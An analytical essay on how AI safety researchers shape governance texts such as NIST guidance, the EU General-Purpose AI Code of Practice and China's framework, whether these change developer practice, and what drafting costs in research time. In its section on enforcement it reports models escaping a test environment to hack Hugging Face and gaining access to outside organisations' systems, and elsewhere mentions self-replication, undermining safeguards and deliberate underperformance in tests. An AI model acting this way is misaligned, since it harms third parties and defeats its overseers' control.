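NIST's influence on the Berkeley group's profile is easier to trace than the profile's influence on NIST. Version 1.1 includes actions from NIST's generative AI profile, and much of the text is excerpted from NIST guidance. The group's traceable influence on NIST came earlier, through its comments. The profile may also have influenced European standards work, since the AI Standards Lab planned to turn parts of a Berkeley profile into contributions to JTC 21.

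No government has endorsed the profile, and a company can ignore it without having to explain why. The Berkeley team argued in Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* that standards like these should be mandatory. But the researchers can update their text without anyone's permission. In February 2026, the Berkeley centre published a separate 67-page profile for AI agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

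### Who gets credit for a revision

NIST also housed the US AI Safety Institute, which published draft guidelines in July 2024 on preventing people from misusing powerful models. The institute's second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), gives developers seven objectives, from identifying how people might misuse a model to disclosing how the company manages the risk.

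Unlike the Code's opening commitments, these guidelines have endnotes that cite research, including METR's work on how much a model's abilities improve with enhancements after training, a GovAI report on giving outside researchers access to models, and a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on responding to incidents after release. This is the best evidence so far that published research can reach government guidance without its authors joining the drafting. The citations show that the staff knew the work, but the staff may have settled on the recommendations first and looked for sources afterwards.

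GovAI's researchers also commented directly. Schuett, Williams and colleagues responded to the first draft in a document with the same title, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, and noted that they had already commented on two other pieces of NIST's work that year. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favoured strict safety rules, wrote in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) that it was pleased to see several changes in line with its earlier feedback. The AI Alliance, an industry-backed group that promotes open AI models, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

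Both groups may be right, since a long document has room for many changes. But if several organisations asked for more guidance for companies other than the original developer, each can claim the new section as a success. Anyone who adds up such claims will probably count some changes more than once.

### Zero drafts

NIST is also piloting "zero drafts" to get formal standards started faster. A zero draft is a complete early text that NIST writes and offers to a standards body as the basis for a voluntary standard. NIST chooses a topic with enough science behind it, publishes an outline, collects comments, and then writes and revises a full draft. The pilot's two topics are public documentation of models and datasets, and testing and evaluation. *AI Standards Zero Drafts* (Dunietz) lists several ways to contribute, including email and listening sessions that outside groups can organise.

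The project suits people who cannot spare years for a committee. Anyone can read a zero draft and propose a sentence while the wording is still open, whereas outsiders cannot read JTC 21's early drafts. But some of the civil society participants whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed doubted that such schemes would give them meaningful influence without full participation in the committees. A standards body can still change any part of the draft, and the person who proposed a sentence may not be there to defend it.

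It is also unclear how much time the project will save. NIST put up its project page in March 2025 and released the first full draft, on documentation, 16 months later, in July 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) gives 16 September as the deadline for comments. If a standards body then started work and took the usual 18 to 36 months, the standard would take roughly three to four years in all, so a zero draft saves time only if the committee accepts most of it quickly.

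Safety researchers will probably care more about the testing draft, which is still only an outline. NIST intends it as a general framework that does not focus on specific methods. A researcher with a new test for deception would have little to add, but could propose that evaluators record how hard they tried to draw out a model's abilities.

### What a change of government did

NIST published the second draft of the misuse guidelines, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025 and invited comments until 15 March. The draft was based partly on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January. It was also based on the 2020 law, which a president cannot revoke, but the new administration had different priorities.

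In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained responsible for testing models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for working with companies on voluntary standards. Its new duties included guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. A researcher who had joined in 2024 to write safety guidance could therefore have ended up doing quite different work.

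NIST is now revising the risk management framework. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The plan did not target the clause on ceasing development, but NIST could rewrite any part of the framework during the revision. Federal edits could also affect state law, since a 2025 Texas law offers a legal defence to companies that substantially comply with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile, and a change to the profile could change what that defence requires.

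### Britain's institute and the proposal to take safety to ISO

Safety researchers on staff at the UK's AI Security Institute write its publications. The institute also makes Inspect, widely used free software for running model evaluations. Developers and other evaluators can use it to save work, and their tests then become more alike without anyone having agreed on a standard. Roberts and Ziosi found that guidance, benchmarks and technical reports from government institutes and industry consortia often function much like formal standards. They also found that these organisations work more closely with advanced AI companies than standards bodies do.

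That closeness is useful because a method has to work on real models. It also makes the institute dependent on companies' cooperation, because its methods have no legal force of their own. A staff member can probably influence a method far more than someone who submits a comment, but outsiders usually see only the finished publication and cannot tell what changed during drafting.

In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Kristina Fort proposed in 2024 that such institutes carry frontier safety into international standards. Fort argued that they combine technical expertise with the credibility of a government body, already work with one another across borders, and can bring together the experts in their own countries. Unlike ISO and IEC, they also do not depend on selling standards for income. Fort compared three groupings:

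| Who would cooperate | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that signed a 2024 declaration in Seoul | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The wide membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

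Fort's ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they show a real difficulty. The countries most likely to agree quickly on a safety threshold are too few to represent the world, while SC 42 has enough members but would take much longer.

The proposal shows little public sign of success. A year later, Roberts and Ziosi still found the institutes' ties to standards bodies weak. The US institute, an obvious choice to lead the first two groupings, has since dropped "safety" from its name and has a different brief. In its 2026 paper on best practice, the British institute says only that it hopes its work will later inform formal standards.

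### China's framework

China also has national guidance on severe AI risks. TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024, and a second version followed a year later under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework matches types of risk with technical and organisational measures. Even the first version covered the possibility of future AI systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and trying to take control from humans.

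China's cybersecurity emergency response centre organised the work on the second version, with AI institutes, research organisations and companies taking part. Researchers therefore contribute mainly through institutions that the authorities choose to involve. It is much harder to establish what any of them changed, because there appears to be no public file of comments like NIST's that would let an outsider trace a named researcher's proposal from one draft to the next.

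The framework is not binding, but TC260 also writes detailed security requirements for generative AI services, which matter when companies register those services with the regulator. If researchers get a risk included in the framework, companies could later have to test for it. Chinese researchers therefore have a possible route from guidance to enforcement that Barrett's group lacks in the United States. Foreign researchers have no obvious way to use this route, except by publishing work that Chinese experts decide to take up.

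### Compared with codes and committees

Government guidance is not always quicker to write. NIST's framework took 18 months, as long as the fastest ISO standards, while the EU Code took less than a year from the first call for participants to the final text. NIST did not have to hold a vote, but it chose to consult hundreds of organisations over several drafts. It published the two drafts of the misuse guidelines only six months apart. An institute that publishes its own methods can move faster still, because it can release them when its staff and leadership think they are ready.

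For someone outside government, commenting to NIST resembles commenting on the Code. A single drafting team can accept a good sentence, and no company's delegate can block it. But the commenter cannot defend the sentence in drafting meetings and may never learn why it was rejected. The Berkeley group asked NIST to give feedback to people who submit material for its online playbook and to let them resubmit. An institute employee has more influence than an outside commenter, probably closer to a Code chair's than a committee member's, but a minister or agency head can overrule the employee.

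Guidance is also the easiest of these documents for a government to withdraw. A US agency can rewrite its framework, and a new president can revoke an executive order on the first day. The EU Code is harder to withdraw because it is tied to duties in the AI Act, which the Parliament and member states would have to agree to change. ISO standards also change more slowly, since committees typically revise them every five years. But a government cannot withdraw copies that other people have made. The Berkeley profile quotes NIST's clause on ceasing development, so developers could still read it there if NIST deleted the original.

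## Whether the drafted rules change what developers do

By early August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole Code of Practice. The European Commission adds names as it confirms signatures, and by April 2026 its list had 28, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter.

Some companies signed a text they disliked. Google's Kent Walker promised to sign but warned that the Code could slow AI development in Europe. Meta's Joel Kaplan made much the same complaint, and Meta did not sign. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) concluded that technology companies may complain about EU rules but will mostly try to comply. That was a fair reading of the signatures, but companies risked little by signing because the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

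The total also makes the safety chapter look more widely adopted than it is, because most of the 28 companies are probably too small to train a model in the Act's most capable class. It matters more to safety researchers that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed, and that Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list. Those two still have to meet the Act's duties, but the drafters' wording affects them only indirectly.

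### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but according to Tech Policy Press, the Commission could not investigate companies, order corrective measures or impose fines until a year later. That year gives some idea of what a written rule achieves without enforcement. Every provider has to publish a summary of its training content, using the AI Office's template. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, many providers had given only sketchy information or none by late August 2026.

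Companies neglected a form that the law requires them to complete, which is a bad sign for the Code. This may not be typical, though, because companies fear copyright claims over their training data and have less to lose by describing a safety test.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv what the Commission wanted to know about safety:

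- how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to external evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The Commission did not send these questions to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for ignoring it.

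The question about external evaluators matters most for judging the drafters' influence. Microsoft and several industry groups wanted external evaluation to be voluntary, but the chairs kept it as a requirement with exemptions. A year later, officials with the power to impose fines were asking companies how they carry out external evaluation. The AI Office might have asked this without the Code, since it reads Article 55 itself as calling for external evaluators, but a company that signed the Code can no longer reply that internal testing is always enough.

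It is less certain that the AI Office can check the answers. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its powers took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all of them worked on safety, the total would be 78, fewer than the 100 in a proposal the chairs had backed. In November 2026 several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders, urging them to enforce the rules fully. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

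### Two escapes and the exemption for research

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Days later Anthropic said that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act.

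OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. As of 6 December it had opened none. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

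The Commission may not have the power to punish either company over the incidents. The Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market or in service (MLex, 2026). Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover them.

This argument has two possible rebuttals. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test that ends up on another company's servers has arguably become real-world testing, though the developer never intended that. Second, Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The second rebuttal seems stronger if the models were already on sale, or were closely related to models that were, because the duty to assess risk would then already apply. MLex calls the law unclear on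 escapes of this kind, and some lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the Act needs updating.

Drafters cannot solve this problem, because a code cannot extend the law it interprets. If the exemption applies, even an excellent clause on containing models during tests would be unenforceable in the kind of accident it was meant to prevent. If the exemption does not apply, the Commission will need a standard for judging whether the companies assessed the risk properly. Both companies have signed the Code, so its safety chapter would be the obvious standard, and this would be the first serious test of the chairs' wording.

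### New practice, old practice or catching up

A company that follows a clause may be doing something new, copying what better companies already did, or continuing what it did before the clause existed. Drafters deserve most credit in the first two cases. Writing down a company's existing practice is still useful if it makes the practice harder to abandon.

Much of the safety chapter described things that some companies already claimed to do. In spring 2025 Lily Stelling, then at the risk management non-profit SaferAI, and other researchers searched companies' safety frameworks, model reports and other public documents for passages matching each safety measure in the third draft. For most measures they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They did not assess compliance, and a relevant passage can commit a company to much less than the measure would. But the result makes it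 hard to argue that the drafters invented most of the Code, or that it was unworkable for industry.

Five companies are also fewer than half of those they reviewed, so many others could still catch up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median.

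The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions about risk and who checks them, where the best practices together scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. The Code devotes a whole commitment to governance. If the Code improves anything quickly, it will probably be governance, because companies can copy it from banks and airlines without waiting for new science.

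Judging by the scores, signing the Code also did not quickly bring public documents up to a high standard, since Cohere had signed it and came last. However, the study appeared eight months before the AI Office could fine anyone, Cohere may not have a model that is subject to the safety duties, and companies can give the AI Office a fuller framework than the one they publish. Stelling and colleagues also caution that scoring involves judgement and that written commitments may not reflect what companies do.

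A company could also have better habits than its documents suggest. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research showing that companies kept their previous voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on ways of tracing AI-generated content, such as watermarks, and worst on securing model weights, the files someone would have to copy to steal a model.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies have weakened their frameworks over time without explaining why. The Code could slow this, because a signatory has to justify its framework to the AI Office. Other laws may have the opposite effect. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, which gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep the promises vague.

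A few practices are almost certainly new, because before the Act no AI company had to give a European regulator its unredacted safety framework or report serious incidents to one. The rules probably caused OpenAI's notification after the Hugging Face hack, for example. But the duty to report comes from the Act, and the drafters added only details such as deadlines and what reports must contain.

### OpenAI's framework before and after the Code

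OpenAI offers a useful comparison because it published safety frameworks both before and after the final Code. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came out in April 2025, three months before the Code, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026, ten months after it. The second document is the public summary of the framework that the Code requires, and it is also OpenAI's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

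| Subject | April 2025 | May 2026 | Likeliest reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and cyber capabilities | "High" and "Critical" thresholds | Tiers 2 and 3, in nearly the same words, with a new tier 1 below them | The Code's demand for risk tiers, applied to existing thresholds |
| Harmful manipulation | In neither the tracked categories nor those under research | A named systemic risk, without tiers | The Code |
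| Loss of control | Split between self-improvement and several research categories | One category with three tiers, mostly "exploratory" | The Code, California's law or OpenAI's own plans |
| Harm severe enough to count | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | California's law |

The largest change, in the last row, probably did not result from the drafters' work, because California's law uses the same figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in its definition of catastrophic risk. A reader who compared only the Code and OpenAI's two documents could easily credit the chairs with this change, which lowered the company's threshold to a small fraction of what it was.

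OpenAI's own plans could explain much of the change on loss of control. In April 2025 the company was already studying whether models could copy themselves, undermine safeguards or deliberately underperform in tests, and it planned to develop ways to measure these abilities. It had also borrowed safety practices from competitors before any regulator told it to. It modelled two of its internal reports on Anthropic's policy, and Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

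The addition of harmful manipulation to developers' frameworks is the change most likely to be an effect of the Code. The Code lists it as a risk to assess, but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it. Other developers besides OpenAI also added the subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that several developers updated their frameworks in 2025 with new sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment or models that replicate themselves.

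But OpenAI did little about manipulation, at least in public. It calls its approach exploratory, sets no tiers, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That may be right, since an influence operation is easier to spot across thousands of accounts than in a laboratory. Still, a researcher who spent weeks defending this item in the Code would have secured a definition and a few paragraphs of explanation, but no public threshold at which OpenAI must act. The unredacted version may contain more.

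OpenAI presents the changes as a continuation of its earlier work. Its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) says that the EU codes the company signed "build on work we have advanced". In announcing the new framework, OpenAI (2026) calls the older one the "foundation" and says that it includes practices beyond what the law requires. A company has an interest in saying that it was responsible all along, but the nearly identical thresholds support OpenAI's claim of continuity. On the public evidence, the Code made OpenAI reorganise its commitments, add one risk and explain itself to a regulator. Neither document shows that OpenAI tested a model differently or delayed a release because of the Code.

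### Interpreting the Code after publication

The chairs left important terms open, including who counts as a qualified external evaluator, and the AI Office has started to settle them. If its criteria are too strict, few evaluators will qualify, and more companies can use the Code's exemption for those that cannot find one. If the criteria are too loose, a company can hire an evaluator that is incompetent or financially dependent on it.

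The AI Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the risk concerned, know how to run evaluations, and be free from the company's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Office invited experts in June 2026 through the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), selected 20 organisations, and presented the proposal to 19 of them at an online workshop on 15 July. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, participants suggested clarifications and criteria for independence, and raised some concerns. The Office published its response in October and said its views may change as the field develops.

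That workshop had a few dozen participants at most, compared with nearly 1,000 for the Code, and evaluation researchers understand its subject better than almost anyone. The exercise took about four months, but researchers only had to apply, do some reading and attend a meeting. There was a conflict of interest, however, because the Office chose organisations partly for their experience in evaluating models, and some of them were presumably commenting on a scoring system that would later apply to them.

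The other example is the October 2026 report on who inside a company answers for systemic risk. The European Commission's summary lists four responsibilities that a signatory has to assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. The people who hold these responsibilities must also get enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report concentrates on assigning the roles because that is what most needs clarifying. Stelling and colleagues also found the widest gap between typical and best practice in this area, so a good checklist could change what companies do more than a clause on a subject they already handle well.

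The Act also has a permanent Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a repost of a Commission press release. The European Commission appoints them for renewable terms of 24 months, and most are academics. In October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, and on whether models are becoming harder to monitor. Its members can therefore advise the AI Office on an ongoing case, which the chairs of the Code no longer do in that role.

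On a narrow technical question, helping to interpret the Code probably gives a researcher about as much influence as helping to draft it, and takes far less time. But interpreters are limited to the text the drafters wrote. A workshop can decide what "qualified" means only because the chairs kept the requirement for external evaluation, and it cannot restore the separate commitment on whistleblowers that was dropped from the final text. The AI Office can also change its interpretation without anyone else's agreement, while changing the Code requires a new version for companies to sign.

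### ISO/IEC 42001 and other standards

It is too early to measure the effect of Europe's AI standards. The first, EN 18286, became applicable only in October 2026, and most of the duties it supports start in December 2027 or later. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, has existed since December 2023, so companies have had time to adopt it. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

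A certificate means that an auditor has checked whether the company has policies, assigned roles and regular reviews for managing its AI, not that a model passed a particular safety test. Anthropic already had its own safety framework and later received the highest score from Stelling and colleagues, so the standard may have certified existing good habits more than it created new ones. This fits Cihon's observation that standards mostly spread what the best companies already do. Any real effect would show up among weaker companies, which are not on a list of certified industry leaders.

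OpenAI's new framework suggests that a standard is more effective when customers ask for it. The company writes that ISO 42001 and NIST's framework are among the documents that inform its approach to safety, which commits it to nothing specific. It is more definite about information security, where it says its programme is "aligned with" ISO 27001 and three related standards and supported by SOC 2 evaluations, which are outside audits that business customers often ask for. Security standards have had decades to become a condition of doing business. AI safety standards don't yet have customers demanding them, because most of the people a dangerous model would harm are not its buyers.

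### What would show a real effect

The most convincing evidence would be a company changing a test, a safeguard or a release date because of a clause that no other law contains and that the company had not already planned to follow. Several comparisons could help to find one:

- **Clauses that the chairs kept and clauses that they dropped.** If companies improved external evaluation but not protection for whistleblowers, the text probably made some difference. If they improved both equally, something else was driving them.
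- **Signatories and non-signatories.** Meta has the same legal duties as Google but has not accepted the Code's measures. The comparison is imperfect, because a company that refuses to sign may differ in other ways too.
- **The same scoring repeated later.** Stelling and colleagues' scores from December 2025 predate enforcement. If the lowest scores rose towards 54% by 2027 while the highest barely moved, that would point to weaker companies catching up, although California's law could again explain part of it.
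- **The number of independent evaluations before release.** This would measure conduct directly, provided that evaluators also reported how much access and time they had.

The AI Office is best placed to do this work because it receives unredacted frameworks and can ask for earlier versions. It has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their practices after the summer's incidents. Their answers could show whether such incidents change a company's behaviour more than a code does. The Office could publish totals without naming companies, such as how many signatories added an evaluation or postponed a release to comply.

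## What drafting costs in time and research

Even when a researcher writes a clause that makes a company test its models better, they could have spent that time on something else. Chairing a working group for ten months takes far more time than sending a single comment, but few people have estimated how much other work either displaces.

### What the chairs signed up for

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* described the role of chair of the Code of Practice as involving "weekly time commitments and intensive working periods" from September 2024 to April 2025, but did not give a number of hours. The AI Office paid neither the chairs nor the other participants, though it expected a contractor to help the chairs with logistics. Chairs could not have a financial interest that might affect their independence, so they could hardly ask an AI company to pay for their time.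 Presumably they did some of the work during hours paid for by their universities and think tanks, and the rest on evenings and weekends.

The Code was planned for the end of April 2025, about 30 weeks after the kick-off meeting, but came out in July, after about 40 weeks. A researcher who had arranged to be away from other work until the end of April would have needed about ten more weeks.

The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) gives an idea of what an intensive drafting period involved. In the week after the first draft came out, the chairs answered questions and polled participants in working group meetings. They presented the draft to national experts on 27 November, outlined their work to the AI Board on 10 December and met a working group of the European Parliament the next day. They also had workshops with providers and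 354 written comments to go through before the second draft came out on 19 December. Reading them all would take almost 30 hours at five minutes per comment, although the chairs may have divided them up. For January, working group meetings were scheduled on five consecutive days, followed by workshops with providers and then with member states.

In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk to safety researchers, SaferAI founder Campos (2025) described ten months of "pretty intense drafting" and more than ten workshops with AI developers. Campos considers the Code a major success but did not say how many hours the drafting took.

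None of the chairs appears to have published a figure for the hours they spent on drafting. Confidentiality may be one reason, since each chair signed a declaration not to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the AI Office approves in writing. The Office probably doesn't want to protect a detail like "about 15 hours a week", and a chair could ask for permission to share it. By 2030 the chairs' estimates will be less reliable, since few people keep timesheets for unpaid work.

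Figures for standards committees are hardly better, and come mostly from remarks in interviews. One expert, for example, told Roberts and Ziosi that company representatives put in 80 hours a week and civil society five. A newcomer may need 18 months to learn the procedure, which would take about 390 hours at five hours a week.

### A rough estimate

The table below is an illustration based on real numbers of chairs and comments but assumed hours. A working year is taken to be 1,700 hours.

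| Work on the Code | Assumed time | Total hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 chairs | 10 to 25 hours a week for 40 weeks | 5,200 to 13,000 | 3 to 8 |
| 354 comments on the first draft | 10 to 20 hours each | 3,540 to 7,080 | 2 to 4 |
| Both | | 8,740 to 20,080 | 5 to 12 |

If the world has 1,000 full-time safety researchers, 5 to 12 working years is about 0.5% to 1.2% of their combined annual work. The 1,000 is also an assumption, since any count depends on whether it includes governance researchers, doctoral students, and company engineers who spend half their time on safety. The share would double with 500 researchers and halve with 2,000.

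The total depends most on how many comments it includes. Raising the chairs' weekly hours from 10 to 25 adds 7,800 hours, and doubling the time per comment adds about 3,500. But the table counts only comments on the first draft, and the Commission counted more than 1,600 written submissions over the whole process. At 10 to 20 hours each, the rest would add roughly 12,500 to 25,000 hours and more than double the total.

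Much of that time came from people other than safety researchers. Four of the 13 chairs worked on transparency and copyright, and many of the comments came from companies, trade associations and groups representing authors and publishers. If safety researchers wrote one in five of the 1,600 submissions, and all nine chairs of the safety chapter count as safety researchers, the Code would have taken 6,800 to 15,400 hours of their time, or 4 to 9 working years. That is less than 1% of a year's work for a field of 1,000 people. The assumed time per comment may well be too high, since the form allowed only about 300 words per answer, but an organisation that has to agree on its position internally can easily spend 20 hours on a short text.

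Standards work could take a similar amount of the field's time, with less publicity. Twenty researchers who each gave a committee five hours a week, 48 weeks a year, for three years would spend 14,400 hours in total.

The loss of time can be much more serious for an individual. On the same assumptions, a chair gave up 400 to 1,000 hours, or 25% to 60% of a working year. A participant who commented in all four rounds gave up 40 to 80 hours, or one to two working weeks. A technical researcher could reasonably agree to comment but decline to chair.

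### Why some hours cost more than others

The first few hours a week spent on drafting usually take the least time from research, because a researcher can find five hours by turning down some peer review and skipping a conference or two. A researcher who needs 25 hours has to take most of them from research.

Drafters also have little control over when they work. The Code's comment periods were short, and the chairs met almost entirely online, often at short notice and across time zones. Suppose a researcher is training a model to hide its intentions, to find out which tests detect this, and has to check the results every day for a month. If a new draft arrives in the second week, the researcher will have to neglect either the comment or the experiment. The researcher then loses more than the hours spent on the comment, because they also have to work out afterwards where the experiment stood.

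A long absence is worse when the models under study keep changing. At the rate METR reported for time horizons, a researcher who left for ten months would return to models that can handle tasks about seven times as long. Some experiments would need repeating on the new models, and a few would no longer be worth finishing.

The amount of research lost to drafting probably depends most on who does the drafting. Suppose nine researchers each spend 500 hours on a text, and one of them does research ten times as valuable as each of the others does. That person contributes a ninth of the hours but accounts for more than half of the lost research. Nobody can measure such ratios well, especially in advance. But they explain how someone can believe both that drafting took less than 1% of the field's time and that it wasn't worth the research lost. People who want research to come first are worried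 about a handful of researchers, so a total for the whole field does little to address their concern.

Campos told the audience that few people understand the most advanced AI and even fewer understand how to manage its risks, so having such experts run the process was key to the Code's success. Because there are so few of them, their work is also hard to replace when drafting takes them away from research.

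### Who gets credit

Standards usually do not list their authors, so a researcher can spend three years on one and have nothing to put in the publications section of a CV. Exceptions include a type of early specification published by DIN, the German standards body.

Radauer, Baronowski and colleagues (2022), in *Scoping study for supporting the development of a code of practice*, studied how researchers deal with standards. (The code in the title is a guide for scientists, unrelated to the one for AI models.) They used a European Commission survey with valid answers from 1,020 projects in Horizon 2020, a large EU research programme, interviewed experts, and examined 40 of the projects in detail. According to their interviews, institutions often do not treat standards work as a valid research output, so it does little for scientists' careers and they have little direct incentive to do it.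 The survey went to projects that already showed signs of standards activity, so it cannot be used to estimate how many researchers avoided standards work altogether because of the lack of credit.

Radauer and colleagues found research and formal standardisation hard to synchronise, partly because a standard can take much longer than the project that prompted it. A researcher on a three-year grant may develop a better model test in the second year, propose it to a committee in the third, and have no salary by the time the committee discusses comments on the proposal. The committee can also reject the proposal, even if a standards body was a partner in the research project.

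Universities could change some of this. Radauer and colleagues describe a proposal to count the committee seats that researchers hold and the committees they chair, and to look at which publications a standard cites. Roberts and Ziosi suggest crediting academics' contributions in a similar way to citations. Most of these numbers would be easy to collect, but they measure attendance better than influence. For example, a researcher who contributed nothing during three years on a committee would look more productive than one who fixed a bad test in an afternoon.

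The Code's chairs got more recognition than people who draft a standard usually do, because the chairs' names are on the front pages of the chapters. The people who sent comments got much less, even if the chairs adopted their wording.

Spending 400 hours on drafting could set back or advance a researcher's career, depending on their job. A doctoral student or junior professor needs papers, and ten months without one can do lasting damage. Someone at an AI policy non-profit may impress funders more with a chapter of the Code than with another paper. For a government employee, drafting may be the job itself.

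### Scientists on German standards committees

There is some evidence on whether scientists who write standards do less research, but it comes from materials science. Data on more than 600 researchers at Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing (BAM) link their publications and patents to their work on standards committees at various levels. Researchers who produced more high-quality scientific publications were less likely to take part in committees, while those who wrote more technical and industry-oriented publications were more likely to. Patenting seemed to conflict with standards work in only a few versions of the analysis.

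The first result is a correlation with at least three possible explanations. Committee meetings may take time away from research. Scientists who enjoy applied problems may write for industry and join committees, and would have published little in leading journals anyway. Or the most successful authors may stay away because they have more to lose, in which case the institute avoids most of the loss of research. The data do not show whether scientists publish less after joining a committee, or how many fewer papers they write because of a year of meetings.

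Researchers with higher academic qualifications were more likely to join, which counts against the idea that committees attract only weaker scientists.

In *Publishing, patenting, and standardization*, Blind, Pohlisch and Zi (2018) surveyed 129 BAM researchers about their motives for each activity and the barriers to it. The researchers treated publishing as a baseline activity. They patented for commercial reasons, but worked on standards mainly because they found the work rewarding in itself. The barriers lay mostly in the activity or in the system around it. If safety researchers are similar, modest pay might not attract many more of them to drafting, though it could help those who already want to take part and cannot afford to. The survey also suggests that some drafters would be unhappy to give up the work, even if an outside adviser thought they could use the time better.

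Companies may find it easier than individual researchers to combine publishing with developing standards. An analysis of German firms by Blind and others found that 26% of those active in innovation published, patented or developed standards, and that 22% of these did more than one. Firms gained less from combining patenting with either publishing or developing standards than they would have from each separately. The analysis found no significant link in either direction between publishing and developing standards. This does not contradict the BAM results, because a firm can send one employee to the committee and leave another in the laboratory. A safety organisation with 30 staff could also divide the work this way, but a researcher working alone could not.

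The BAM findings apply only partly to AI safety. BAM is a materials research and testing institute, and its scientists study materials that have long been measured, so a committee can often write down a method that already works. Many safety researchers are still looking for methods. Drafting would take them further from their research than it takes a scientist who helps to standardise a hardness test, and would probably set that research back more. People who evaluate AI models are the closest equivalent to BAM's scientists, since much of what they know about running a careful test could go straight into a standard. Drafting the Code also took ten intensive months, whereas most committee work continues for years, and a researcher can postpone a paper more easily than keep up two jobs for that long.

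### What drafters get back

Drafting can also lead to research, and at least one chair remained a productive researcher. Marta Ziosi, one of the nine people who wrote the safety chapter, published interviews with 50 standards experts with Huw Roberts in 2025 and was the first author of the 2026 review of open problems in managing frontier AI risks. Both cover questions that a drafter of the Code would have had to think about. Ziosi might have published more without the Code, and governance research is much closer to drafting than experiments on models are.

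Other people can use the drafts too. Lily Stelling and other researchers, for example, compared companies' documents with the third draft. The AI Standards Lab's catalogue likewise grew out of work for a standards committee.

Parts of the Code are close to research. Campos had not seen better lists of the dangerous things a model might be able to do or tend to do, or of the tools and access that would make it more dangerous. A drafter who had worked on those lists would have most of a review article. Campos also thought the Code largely improved on SaferAI's published framework for managing AI risks. Campos advocates this kind of work, so others may be less impressed, but the praise is generous given that the Code partly replaces Campos's own framework.

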